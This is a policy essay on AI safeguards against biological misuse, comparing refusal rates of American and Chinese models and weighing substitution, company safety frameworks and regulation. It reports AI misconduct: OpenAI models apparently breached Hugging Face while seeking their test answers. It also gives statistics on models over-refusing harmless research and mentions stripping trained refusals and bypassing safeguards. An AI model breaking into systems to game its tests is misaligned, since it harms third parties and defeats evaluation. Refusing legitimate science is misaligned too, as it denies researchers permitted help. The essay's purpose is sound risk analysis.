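| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31 | 60.7 (GLM-5.2) | 61 |

Even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3% on the human pathogen questions, well above the experts.

Reflection did not test hosted American models, but its virology questions allow a rough comparison. They come from the Virology Capabilities Test, on which Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%. Reflection used a newer version of the test and left out questions with images, so small differences in score are not meaningful. But human experts scored about the same on both versions, which suggests that they are similarly hard. If so, Chinese models lag little, if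 at all, behind American ones on written virology questions.

Hosted models did better on longer tasks, at least at the start of the year. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), published in January, tested how well AI agents analyse biological data. The best open-weight models often produced workable analyses, but their results varied more than those of the best hosted models, and they more often failed to deliver the final product. Newer open-weight models have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed.

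Reflection also ran a trial in which twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, half of them with Beam and half with Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Most of the difference came from a single Kimi K3 user, who scored 56. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial was too small to establish that, and it had no comparison group with only the internet. Still, the result fits the larger laboratory trial of 2025, in which most novices failed with or without AI.

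None of these tests covers the most important case, a trained biologist using the newest Chinese model. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic said in August could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. If skill in biology keeps pace with general ability, anyone with enough hardware can now run a model about as capable as Fable 5 without Anthropic's filters. This is an inference, because the published comparisons don't include Kimi K3.1 Pro.

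### How widely people use Chinese models

Downloading a Chinese model is easy and common. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts 1.15 billion downloads of open Chinese language models by March 2026, compared with 723 million of American ones. The Chinese total overtook the American one in late July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen is the most used family of open models.

Mozilla estimates that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of revenue. It counted seven Chinese open-weight models among the ten most used on OpenRouter in August. OpenRouter is a single marketplace that attracts software developers, so the count probably overstates the Chinese models' share among the general public.

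These figures are a poor measure of how many people could get dangerous help. Download counts include repeat downloads and many small models with little biological knowledge. The most capable open-weight models are also very large (Beam has 501 billion parameters), so few people can run them at home. Most users rent computing power or go through a company that hosts the model. But Chinese models are popular enough that using one attracts no attention.

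### Which models refuse dangerous requests?

Refusal is easier to test than ability, because the tester only has to ask. The most detailed comparison is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from the American biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It put 542 requests, written by fifteen specialists with doctorates, to 52 models from ten developers. A model should refuse 398 of the requests when they come from a member of the public. Of these, 249 concern catastrophic harm and 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse. The other 144 are harmless, though some are borderline. The testers gave each model every request ten times and did not try to trick it. A jury of three AI models then decided whether each reply contained the substance of what was requested.

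The table shows some of the results for the 398 dangerous requests. Marshall and colleagues retested four of the hosted models on 2 July. For those four, the table gives the July figures, with the May figures in brackets.

| Model | Country | Weights | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | Hosted | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | Hosted | 95.0% (94.9%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | Hosted | 73.5% (45.5%) |
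| Grok 4.20 | US | Hosted | 68.0% (80.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 | US | Hosted | 52.3% (67.2%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | Open | 47.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | US | Hosted | 41.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Open | 33.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Open | Under 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | Open | 5.6% |

Premise 2, that American and allied safeguards withhold the help, is largely true of Anthropic's strongest models but much less true of the rest. In July, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro between them answered about 60% of the dangerous requests, so someone whom Claude refused could have got most of the answers from other American models. Among allied models, those from the French company Mistral refused only about one request in ten. Even for the strictest Claude models, more than 40% of the dangerous requests they answered were on the same topic. Marshall and colleagues did not name the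 topic, because most of the 52 models answered every question on it.

Chinese models were even more permissive. DeepSeek-V3.1 on its own answered 379 of the 398 requests. The newer GLM-5.2 refused six times as often but still answered two out of three.

The retests suggest that a developer can change these results quickly. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for dangerous requests rose by 28 percentage points, while it answered almost as many harmless ones as before. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive over the same period. A ranking of hosted models can therefore go out of date within weeks.

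The test counts incorrect answers to dangerous questions the same as correct ones, so it shows how much information a model might give away, not how much uplift that information provides. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* nevertheless concludes that the best safeguards offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. That would be true if the permissive models' answers were as good as those the strict models withhold, but nobody has yet graded the answers.

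Government tests also suggest this. CAISI put a private set of sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2 and several other models. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models, but far more than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters. The Chinese models' results therefore show what someone with a downloaded copy would get. Z.ai's own service might refuse more. In adversarial tests, where testers try to talk a model out of refusing, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist better than the DeepSeek and Kimi models that CAISI tested.

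Chinese researchers have also tested for these dangers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory sorted recent Chinese and American models into green, yellow and red risk zones. It put none in the red zone, which would call for a halt to development or release. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. Those models are now old, but the study is evidence that a leading Chinese laboratory saw the danger in much the same way as American laboratories did.

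### Refusals of legitimate science

Models with strict safeguards also refuse some harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused more dangerous requests than any other model, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. According to Marshall and colleagues, the harmless questions refused were mostly about sensitive topics, and those about general biology were refused less often. This still affects vaccine researchers, whose everyday questions are likely to be about sensitive topics.

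LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* also found that AI agents refuse a significant share of routine research tasks. The company, which sells software to biologists, says refusals depend more on the wording of a request than on the biology behind it.

Chinese models can be overcautious too. In *RefusalBench*, another set of biology requests, nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous ones. One of the nine, Kimi K2.6, also refused 91% of the harmless requests, while Grok 4.20 refused 3%. But Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous requests in BioTIER, so a single refusal score is weak evidence of how a model treats biology in general. The two tests use different requests, and the model may respond to features of the wording that have little to do with danger.

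### What survives a download

The retest of Gemini 3.1 Pro gives an idea of how much protection a model can lose without its developer's server filters. In May, none of its refusals came from a filter at Google's interface, but by July nearly all of them did. If Google had published the weights, a downloaded copy would not have had that filter.

Trained refusals come with the download, but users can remove them. CAISI therefore warns that its results for GLM-5.2 show only how easily someone can misuse the model through requests alone. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to train away, which they call tamper resistance. In 2024, Qi and colleagues re-examined two leading methods and found both much less durable than their inventors had believed.

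Leaving dangerous material out of training looks more promising. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch, some of them without documents relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse on tests of that subject but as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with the earlier protections. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and a much larger model might infer more of what the filter had removed.

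Evidence from specialised biological models is less encouraging. These learn from DNA and protein sequences rather than ordinary text, and some developers leave the sequences of dangerous pathogens out of the training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports, from tests on such models, including the open-weight Evo 2, that harmful knowledge may persist despite this filtering and that common techniques can recover it. The result may not apply to chatbots, because a model can learn a good deal about one virus from the sequences of its harmless relatives, whereas practical instructions for making a weapon are harder to reconstruct from ordinary biology.

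Developers have to decide how much to remove. A narrow filter leaves most of virology in place, but a broad one makes the model less useful to medicine. OpenAI removed some material on biological and other weapons before training gpt-oss-120b, yet the model beat the experts on Reflection's questions about human pathogens. The filter may still have worked as intended, because a narrow filter would keep knowledge of how to work with pathogens, which is useful to many legitimate researchers. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing only the information most relevant to catastrophe.

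Few open-weight developers seem to go even that far. Reflection's filters for Beam removed duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, filters aimed at particular harms will come in future training.

### Chinese origin or open weights?

The best-known Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the best-known American ones are mostly hosted, so a simple comparison between the two countries mixes the effect of country of origin with the effect of openness. Comparing only open-weight models removes the difference in openness.

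American open-weight models tend to refuse more than Chinese ones. When Reflection ran the BioTIER requests, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the dangerous ones, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%, including all eight Chinese models but also Nemotron 3 Ultra from the American company Nvidia. The exact figures depend on the method. SecureBio used a different jury and scored gpt-oss-120b at 47.1%, 14 points lower. But a change of jury would not easily explain the gap between the top three and the rest.

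A model's country of origin therefore matters much less to someone able and willing to remove its refusals than to someone who asks a direct question and gives up when it refuses. Without the refusals, the help depends on the model's knowledge, which is similar in both countries. On the questions about human pathogens, Beam and the four next-best models scored within one percentage point of each other.

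OpenAI studied the second situation before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology, to see the worst that someone else might do with the weights. The altered copy was still weaker than o3, OpenAI's hosted model of the time. The researchers also compared it with open-weight Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and on most of the tests at least one of these came close to matching it. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models, but would not advance them substantially. If anything, the comparison overstated how much gpt-oss-120b would add, because the researchers had not given the Chinese models the same training.

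Reflection defended Beam's release with the same reasoning about marginal risk. It rated the biological danger as "Limited", meaning under its rules that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Each such judgement may be correct, but every release raises the baseline for judging the next one, so small increases can add up to a large one that no single developer caused. American and Chinese companies both contribute to this. The comparison also leaves out whether the existing level of risk is acceptable.

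Some Chinese models are available only as hosted services. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus among them. Alibaba has the same control over these models as OpenAI has over GPT-5.5. There is little public testing of hosted Chinese services, so it is unclear whether Alibaba uses that control to block help with dangerous biology.

Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how much Chinese models add to the problem. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading hosted models, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If no Chinese company had published weights, the best open-weight model would have been about three months further behind, assuming American companies had still released the same models. They might have released less, since OpenAI and Reflection both justified their releases partly by what Chinese companies had already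 published.

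## If one system refuses and another answers, how much protection is left?

A refusal by an American model still gives some protection when a Chinese model would answer the same question, because some people will not switch and those who do may get worse help. The refusal becomes nearly worthless only if almost everyone who could do serious harm switches and gets equally good help. This may be close to true of trained biologists when open-weight models already have the abilities they need. Refusing them gives more protection when only the newest hosted models have those abilities, though the lead of those models lasts months rather than years.

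### Weakest links, sums and best shots

Economists treat shared protection as a public good, which benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules for combining separate contributions to a public good. The amount everyone gets can be the sum of the contributions, the smallest of them (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). Scott Barrett applied these rules to international cooperation in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The examples in the table are his.

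| Rule | Example | If one country does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | The total falls by that country's share |
| Weakest link | Eradicating a disease | The whole effort fails |
| Best shot | Learning how to make a vaccine | Nothing is lost if another country succeeds |

Barrett thinks a treaty can help when the outcome depends on countries' combined efforts, but may be the wrong tool for a weakest-link problem, which needs every country to take part. Smallpox eradication succeeded partly through aid. Barrett (2007) explains in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, so others had to help them. China has the capacity to put safeguards on its models, so aid would solve less of the problem there.

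Hirshleifer found that people hold back less under the weakest-link rule than under the other two. The smallest contribution sets the total, so nobody can leave the work to someone else, whereas under the best-shot rule everyone can wait for another to succeed. Harrison and Hirshleifer saw the same pattern in experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. But the weakest-link rule also gives nobody a reason to do more than the least careful participant. If two countries set their safeguards at 8 and 3 on some scale, everyone's protection is 3, and the first country can drop to 3 without reducing it. People who would abandon American safeguards because Chinese ones are weaker are in effect applying this rule.

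Preventing bioterrorism becomes a weakest-link problem when attackers move to wherever the defences are weakest. Barrett counts defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem because a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others, but that isn't quite enough to make it one. If would-be attackers stayed in their own countries, the world's risk would be roughly the sum of the national risks, and any country that stopped some of its own attackers would make everyone safer.

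How much protection AI refusals provide depends on what people do after a refusal. If people gave up when their usual model refused, each careful developer would add to the total protection, but if everyone tried every model, only the most helpful answer available would matter. That answer may not come from the least careful developer, because a small model that answers everything but knows little biology doesn't reduce protection. The companies that matter are those with models near the frontier, and there are far fewer of them than there were countries that had to eliminate smallpox.

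Vaccines and detection work differently. Knowledge of how to make a vaccine is a "best shot" good, meaning that one successful effort is enough, so China's absence cannot spoil it. Vaccine stocks depend on the total that all countries contribute. One good laboratory can identify a new virus for everyone, but only if it gets a sample or a warning. Barrett recalls that Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret, which stopped other countries from defending themselves in time. International rules then required China to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

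### How much help a refusal withholds

Some invented figures show how much depends on switching. Let *r* now be the chance that guarded systems refuse a dangerous request, *s* the chance that a person they refuse reaches an unguarded system, and *q* the share of the uplift that the unguarded system gives. (Earlier, *r* and *s* stood for other quantities.)

The guarded systems answer with probability 1 − *r*, and the person gets the full uplift. They refuse and the person gets a share *q* of it elsewhere with probability *rs*. On average the person gets 1 − *r* + *rsq* of the uplift, so refusals withhold *r*(1 − *sq*) of it. In the table, *r* is 0.9.

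| Situation | *s* | *q* | Uplift withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can switch | 0 | Any | 90% |
| Half switch and get 60% of the uplift | 0.5 | 0.6 | 63% |
| Most switch and get 60% of the uplift | 0.9 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Most switch and get all of it | 0.9 | 1 | 9% |

If every system had the same safeguards, they would withhold 90%. Substitution therefore removes a share *sq* of that protection. The strong version of the argument about China holds only if *sq* is close to 1, which requires both *s* and *q* to be close to 1. If each is 0.8, more than a third of the protection remains.

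The formula also helps show where further effort would help most. In the last row of the table, raising the refusal rate from 90% to 95% would withhold only another half a percentage point of the uplift, while lowering *q* from 1 to 0.95 would withhold another four points. When the alternatives are this good, making them slightly worse does far more than perfecting the refusals. This is a strong reason to want precautions from Chinese developers, and from American developers of open-weight models. American refusals still matter, because if *r* is 0 the safeguards withhold nothing, whatever China does.

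Even imperfect precautions on open-weight models could help a good deal. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* guesses that removing problematic virology data from such models might cut the risk two- or threefold, even though attackers could retrain the models on it. Halving *q* in the last row would raise the uplift withheld from 9% to about 50%. No experiment has tested the essay's guess on a large model.

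The formula leaves out some complications. A patient attacker can ask a guarded system many times, which lowers *r*. And 60% of the uplift may be useless to someone who needs all of it, or enough for someone who lacked only one piece of advice.

### The most dangerous people may switch most easily

The main objection to relying on safeguards is that the people most able to do harm may also be the most able to switch, which a single value of *s* doesn't capture. A trained biologist at an institute can rent computing power or ask a colleague to set up an open-weight model, while a novice may not be able to do either.

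In the earlier invented case, unguarded AI adds 0.4 percentage points of risk through 100 malicious novices and 2 points through five malicious experts. If *r* and *q* are both 0.9, and *s* is 0.3 for novices but 0.95 for experts, the safeguards withhold 66% of the uplift from each novice and 13% from each expert. The average across all 105 people is 63%, but the safeguards remove only about 22% of the added risk, because most of that risk comes from the experts.

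The closest evidence from biology is in the misuse cases Anthropic described in September. Switching took the virologists no effort, because their reselling platform passed refused requests to a competitor's model. For the researcher who fell back on two of Anthropic's weakest models, *q* was low, at least for the help Anthropic could see. That researcher may also have been using other companies' models.

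Anthropic found these people because they were using a hosted model. Someone who uses only a downloaded model leaves no such trace, so experts who want secrecy have a reason to avoid hosted models. Those who do are limited to what the best open-weight model can do.

### The switch at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of substitution is still the one Hugging Face describes in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from July 2026. Staff had a log of more than 17,000 events from the break-in, full of real attack commands that set off the hosted models' safeguards. Using GLM-5.2 running on the company's own computers, they finished in hours work that would usually take days, without sending any of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

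For this user and this task, *s* was 1 and *q* was high. The staff were skilled and had nothing to hide, so the case is much stronger evidence for the objection about capable people than for the idea that a lone novice would switch successfully.

In this case, it was also a defender, not an attacker, who switched from an American system to a Chinese one. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), two OpenAI models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and they were looking for the answers to their tests.

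The refusals did, however, hurt the victim. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, as writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Although Hugging Face's business depends on open models, the company drew a narrower conclusion than Sacks did. It wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines.

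Another remedy is to let verified defenders past the filters. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, says some providers already give special access to researchers who study defence, though academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Such access would make refusals less of a burden on legitimate users, and give them less reason to leave, without lowering *r* for everyone else. Barrett describes a similar problem in pollution control, where strict rules in some countries push industry towards countries with lax ones. Refusals that drive away honest customers could likewise strengthen the companies with the fewest safeguards.

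### Do people find another way when one is blocked?

Criminologists have studied this question, which they call displacement, for decades. The classic case is domestic gas in Britain, which once contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. In 1963 gas accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide, and by 1975 suicides by gas had almost disappeared. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that total suicides also fell, from 5,714 a year to 3,693, while they continued to rise in most other European countries.

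Gas must have caused about 2,290 suicides in 1963, and total suicides fell by 2,021, so few people can have switched to another method unless something else was also reducing suicide. Clarke and Mayhew concluded that removing an opportunity can prevent even deeply motivated acts.

The evidence in Clarke and Mayhew's later work, *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), is less clear. Safer gas had a smaller effect on total suicides in Scotland and the Netherlands. They attributed this to a general rise in suicide in both countries that hid the benefit, but they could not rule out that some people had switched to other methods.

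The gas case is an imperfect guide to AI. A suicidal crisis may pass in hours or days, but someone planning a biological attack has months to look for another model. The alternatives to gas were also harder or more repugnant, whereas a second chatbot works much like the first. Above all, Britain made its whole gas supply safe. American safeguards alone are more like one gas company removing the poison while another company that also supplies every house leaves it in.

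The history supports only the modest claim that *s* is not automatically 1, even for people with a serious purpose. This probably applies best to novices who were already unsure of themselves. Some of those who give up on biology may switch to guns or explosives, which cannot start an epidemic.

### Using the delay

When an American company releases a model with a new ability, the value of *q* for that ability starts well below 1 and rises as open-weight models catch up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that *q* rises steadily from 0.6 to 1 over six months, while *r* and *s* stay at 0.9. The uplift withheld falls from 41% to 9% and averages 25%. Safeguards on each new model therefore provide some months of partial protection against misuse of abilities that no earlier model had.

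The delay is also the best reply to the objection about experts, because even those who are good at switching cannot move to an equally capable system before one exists. This applies only to really new abilities. Chinese models trail American ones by three to eight months on general tests but by little or nothing on written virology questions, so the delay may already be over for that kind of help.

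In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner proposes a way to use these months. She starts from two opposite trends. Training the best model of the day costs more and more, but reproducing any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. She writes that it often takes only a couple of years before something that once needed a world-class computing cluster runs on a high-end gaming chip. Governments can hope to keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but biological misuse requires only a fixed level of ability, which keeps getting cheaper to reach.

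Toner is replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from malicious people indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and adding safeguards. She thinks such a regime would have to watch more and more people and machines, and would become less effective over time. Nuclear weapons are different because they depend on enriched uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that this physical bottleneck made non-proliferation at least somewhat enforceable.

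She calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", when governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples for biology include tighter screening of DNA orders, drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not a biosecurity expert. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that society needs to adapt to AI as well as limit what AI systems can do.

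Few of these measures can be ready in six months, but preparation can start before the ability arrives if people see it coming. Toner therefore wants better forecasts as well as modest delays to open releases. She judged in 2025 that company tests had already given clear warning of models that could help novices make known pathogens. If she is right, governments have had more than a year to prepare for that danger, much longer than the capability lag alone would give them.

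Toner accepts that the time may still be too short. Several new dangers could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more capable. If nobody prepares, a delay mostly postpones the risk. It still has some value because fewer attacks can happen in the meantime, but far less than if people had used the time to prepare.

### When a rival's release lowers the standard

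Some American companies have written comparisons with their rivals into their safety policies. The usual test is marginal risk, meaning how much risk a company's own model adds. If *sq* is high, a company that applies this test will conclude that its model adds little.

OpenAI used this test before it released gpt-oss-120b in 2025. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object that the test rests on "a moving target". They write that within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

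OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) goes further. It allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

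The conditions would stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards secretly or dropping them entirely, but they would still allow a large reduction, because it is easy to be more protective than a rival whose model has no filters. The effect of that reduction would look small until Chinese safeguards improved. Suppose that *sq* is 0.9 and OpenAI lets *r* fall from 0.9 to 0.5. The uplift withheld drops from 9% to 5%, which the company could fairly call a small change. If Chinese developers then put good safeguards on their next models and *sq* fell to 0.2, OpenAI's lower refusal rate would withhold 40% of the uplift, while the old rate would have withheld 72%.

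A more permissive OpenAI model would also weaken other companies' safeguards. People whom Claude refuses would have one more alternative, so Anthropic's refusals would achieve less, and Anthropic could use the same reasoning to relax them. If every company set its standard just above that of the least careful one, the least careful company would determine the standard for all. The companies would then have created the weakest-link problem that their clauses were meant to address. Chinese companies could do the same, since DeepSeek's risk tiers also rely on comparisons with rivals.

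Sacks's rule would lead there faster, because it has none of OpenAI's conditions. GLM-5.2 answered about two-thirds of the dangerous biological requests in SecureBio's test, so under his rule, taken literally, American models should answer them too. But Washington has not consistently pushed in this direction. According to Forlini, a month before Sacks's remark the administration stopped Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by applying export controls to them, after reports that someone had got past Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks.

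A fixed baseline can prevent some of this drift. OpenAI classes a model as highly capable in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same baseline year. A rival's release in 2026 therefore doesn't change whether a model meets that threshold. The release can still affect how much protection OpenAI considers sufficient, because its safety advisers take into account the risk from other developers' models.

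Anthropic has moved part of the way towards OpenAI's position. It originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 it replaced that approach with two lists, one of measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and one of stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to take alone. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this has not happened yet.

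For known biological weapons, the change makes little difference, because Anthropic plans to keep or strengthen its present protections regardless of what others do. It makes more difference for new kinds of weapon. For these, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get past the safeguards, but itself plans only to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more uses.

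Anthropic also requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report if marginal-risk reasoning plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. The company must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

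## Can other governments control Chinese systems without Beijing's consent?

Other governments can control much of what companies do with Chinese models, but very little of what one person does with a downloaded copy. Most legal and economic measures work by putting at risk something an organisation wants to keep, such as its customers or government contracts, and someone planning a biological attack at home has neither. These measures are therefore only a partial answer to premise 5, that nothing else compensates when Chinese systems lack safeguards. Export controls on AI chips, by contrast, delay new Chinese models for everyone who would use them, including a lone attacker.

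### European duties for foreign developers

A government can set conditions for offering a model in its market. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does this for general-purpose models, wherever the developer is based, and it treats a model offered for free download as being on the market. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act exempts most open-weight models from much of its paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026.

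The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters in use at any moment, times the number of word fragments in the training data. For its V3 model in 2024, DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters in use and 14.8 trillion word fragments, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek-V3.1, which builds on that model, answered nearly all the dangerous requests in SecureBio's test. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but only case by case. Newer Chinese models are larger, and some may exceed the threshold.

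A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the duties. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the code acknowledges developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release. It therefore emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

These rules should most affect a company like Alibaba, which could lose revenue from the cloud services it sells in Europe. A start-up that publishes weights from Beijing and has no European office or bank account has much less to fear. If the Commission ordered such a model off the market, European businesses would presumably stop using it, but people could still download the weights.

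The rules could still do some good outside Europe. Developers usually publish one set of weights for the whole world, so if a Chinese company left dangerous biology out of its training data to comply with the rules, every copy of the model would have been trained without it.

### The American review before release

The United States reviews some frontier models before release, but its review leaves out the Chinese models that people can download. The review began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the order encourages developers to give the government early access but doesn't require it, and disclaims any intent to create a licensing system. In August officials showed companies the resulting framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with the most advanced capabilities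 and national security risks, and gives the government 30 days to review them. Nothing in the framework restricts open models after release.

Fortune (2026) pointed out that this leaves out the releases that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering adding open-weight models, but no such change appears to have followed. The administration still hadn't published the framework in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

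The review is less voluntary for American companies than it sounds. Ten days after the order, export controls blocked Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It didn't get approval for a broad launch until July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the administration now licenses frontier models without authority from Congress.

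Such pressure works on companies that need Washington's goodwill. Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions: "China doesn't care about that." Even for American models, the review may do little about biology, because the executive order was mainly about cybersecurity and the framework doesn't clearly define a national security risk.

### Websites and cloud companies

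Governments that cannot regulate a Chinese developer may be able to regulate the businesses that distribute its models. People usually get weights from a sharing site such as Hugging Face, and the largest models need more hardware than most people own. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about 250 gigabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold. MacCarthy argues that the United States could therefore enforce a ban through sharing sites and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

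How well this would work depends on what the business can see. A cloud company that runs a Chinese model for its customers handles every question and answer, so it can add filters, check accounts and keep logs. For those customers, the open-weight model is in effect a hosted one again. A cloud company that only rents out machines may not know which model a customer has loaded. It could check who its customers are, but monitoring what they do on the machines would seriously intrude on ordinary businesses. The operator of a sharing site can see which files people download, but not what they do with them.

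The American proposals focus on security rather than biology. According to Axios, the Trump administration considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the Commerce Department set out good practice for cloud companies that test and monitor models from untrusted developers. A host that had to pay for harm would probably add biological filters or stop offering the riskiest models. But liability is hard to apply to a biological attack, because investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

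A ban on sharing weights would also face a legal challenge. Some commenters told NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that studied open-weight models in 2024, that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, much as some courts have held that it protects open-source software. NTIA also warned that if other countries that can build such models don't restrict them, the risks will persist whatever the United States does.

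Hosting rules don't stop anyone who already has a copy, downloads one from a foreign site, rents machines abroad or owns enough hardware. That last group will grow, because the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Licence terms are even weaker. Meta's licence forbids military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

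### Bans and purchasing rules

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). The chairmen compare these models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen warn that models may be harder to remove, because companies adapt and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

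The chairmen make 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want an effort to build American open-weight models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Without such a list, a purchasing ban would depend on suppliers knowing and admitting which models their products contain.

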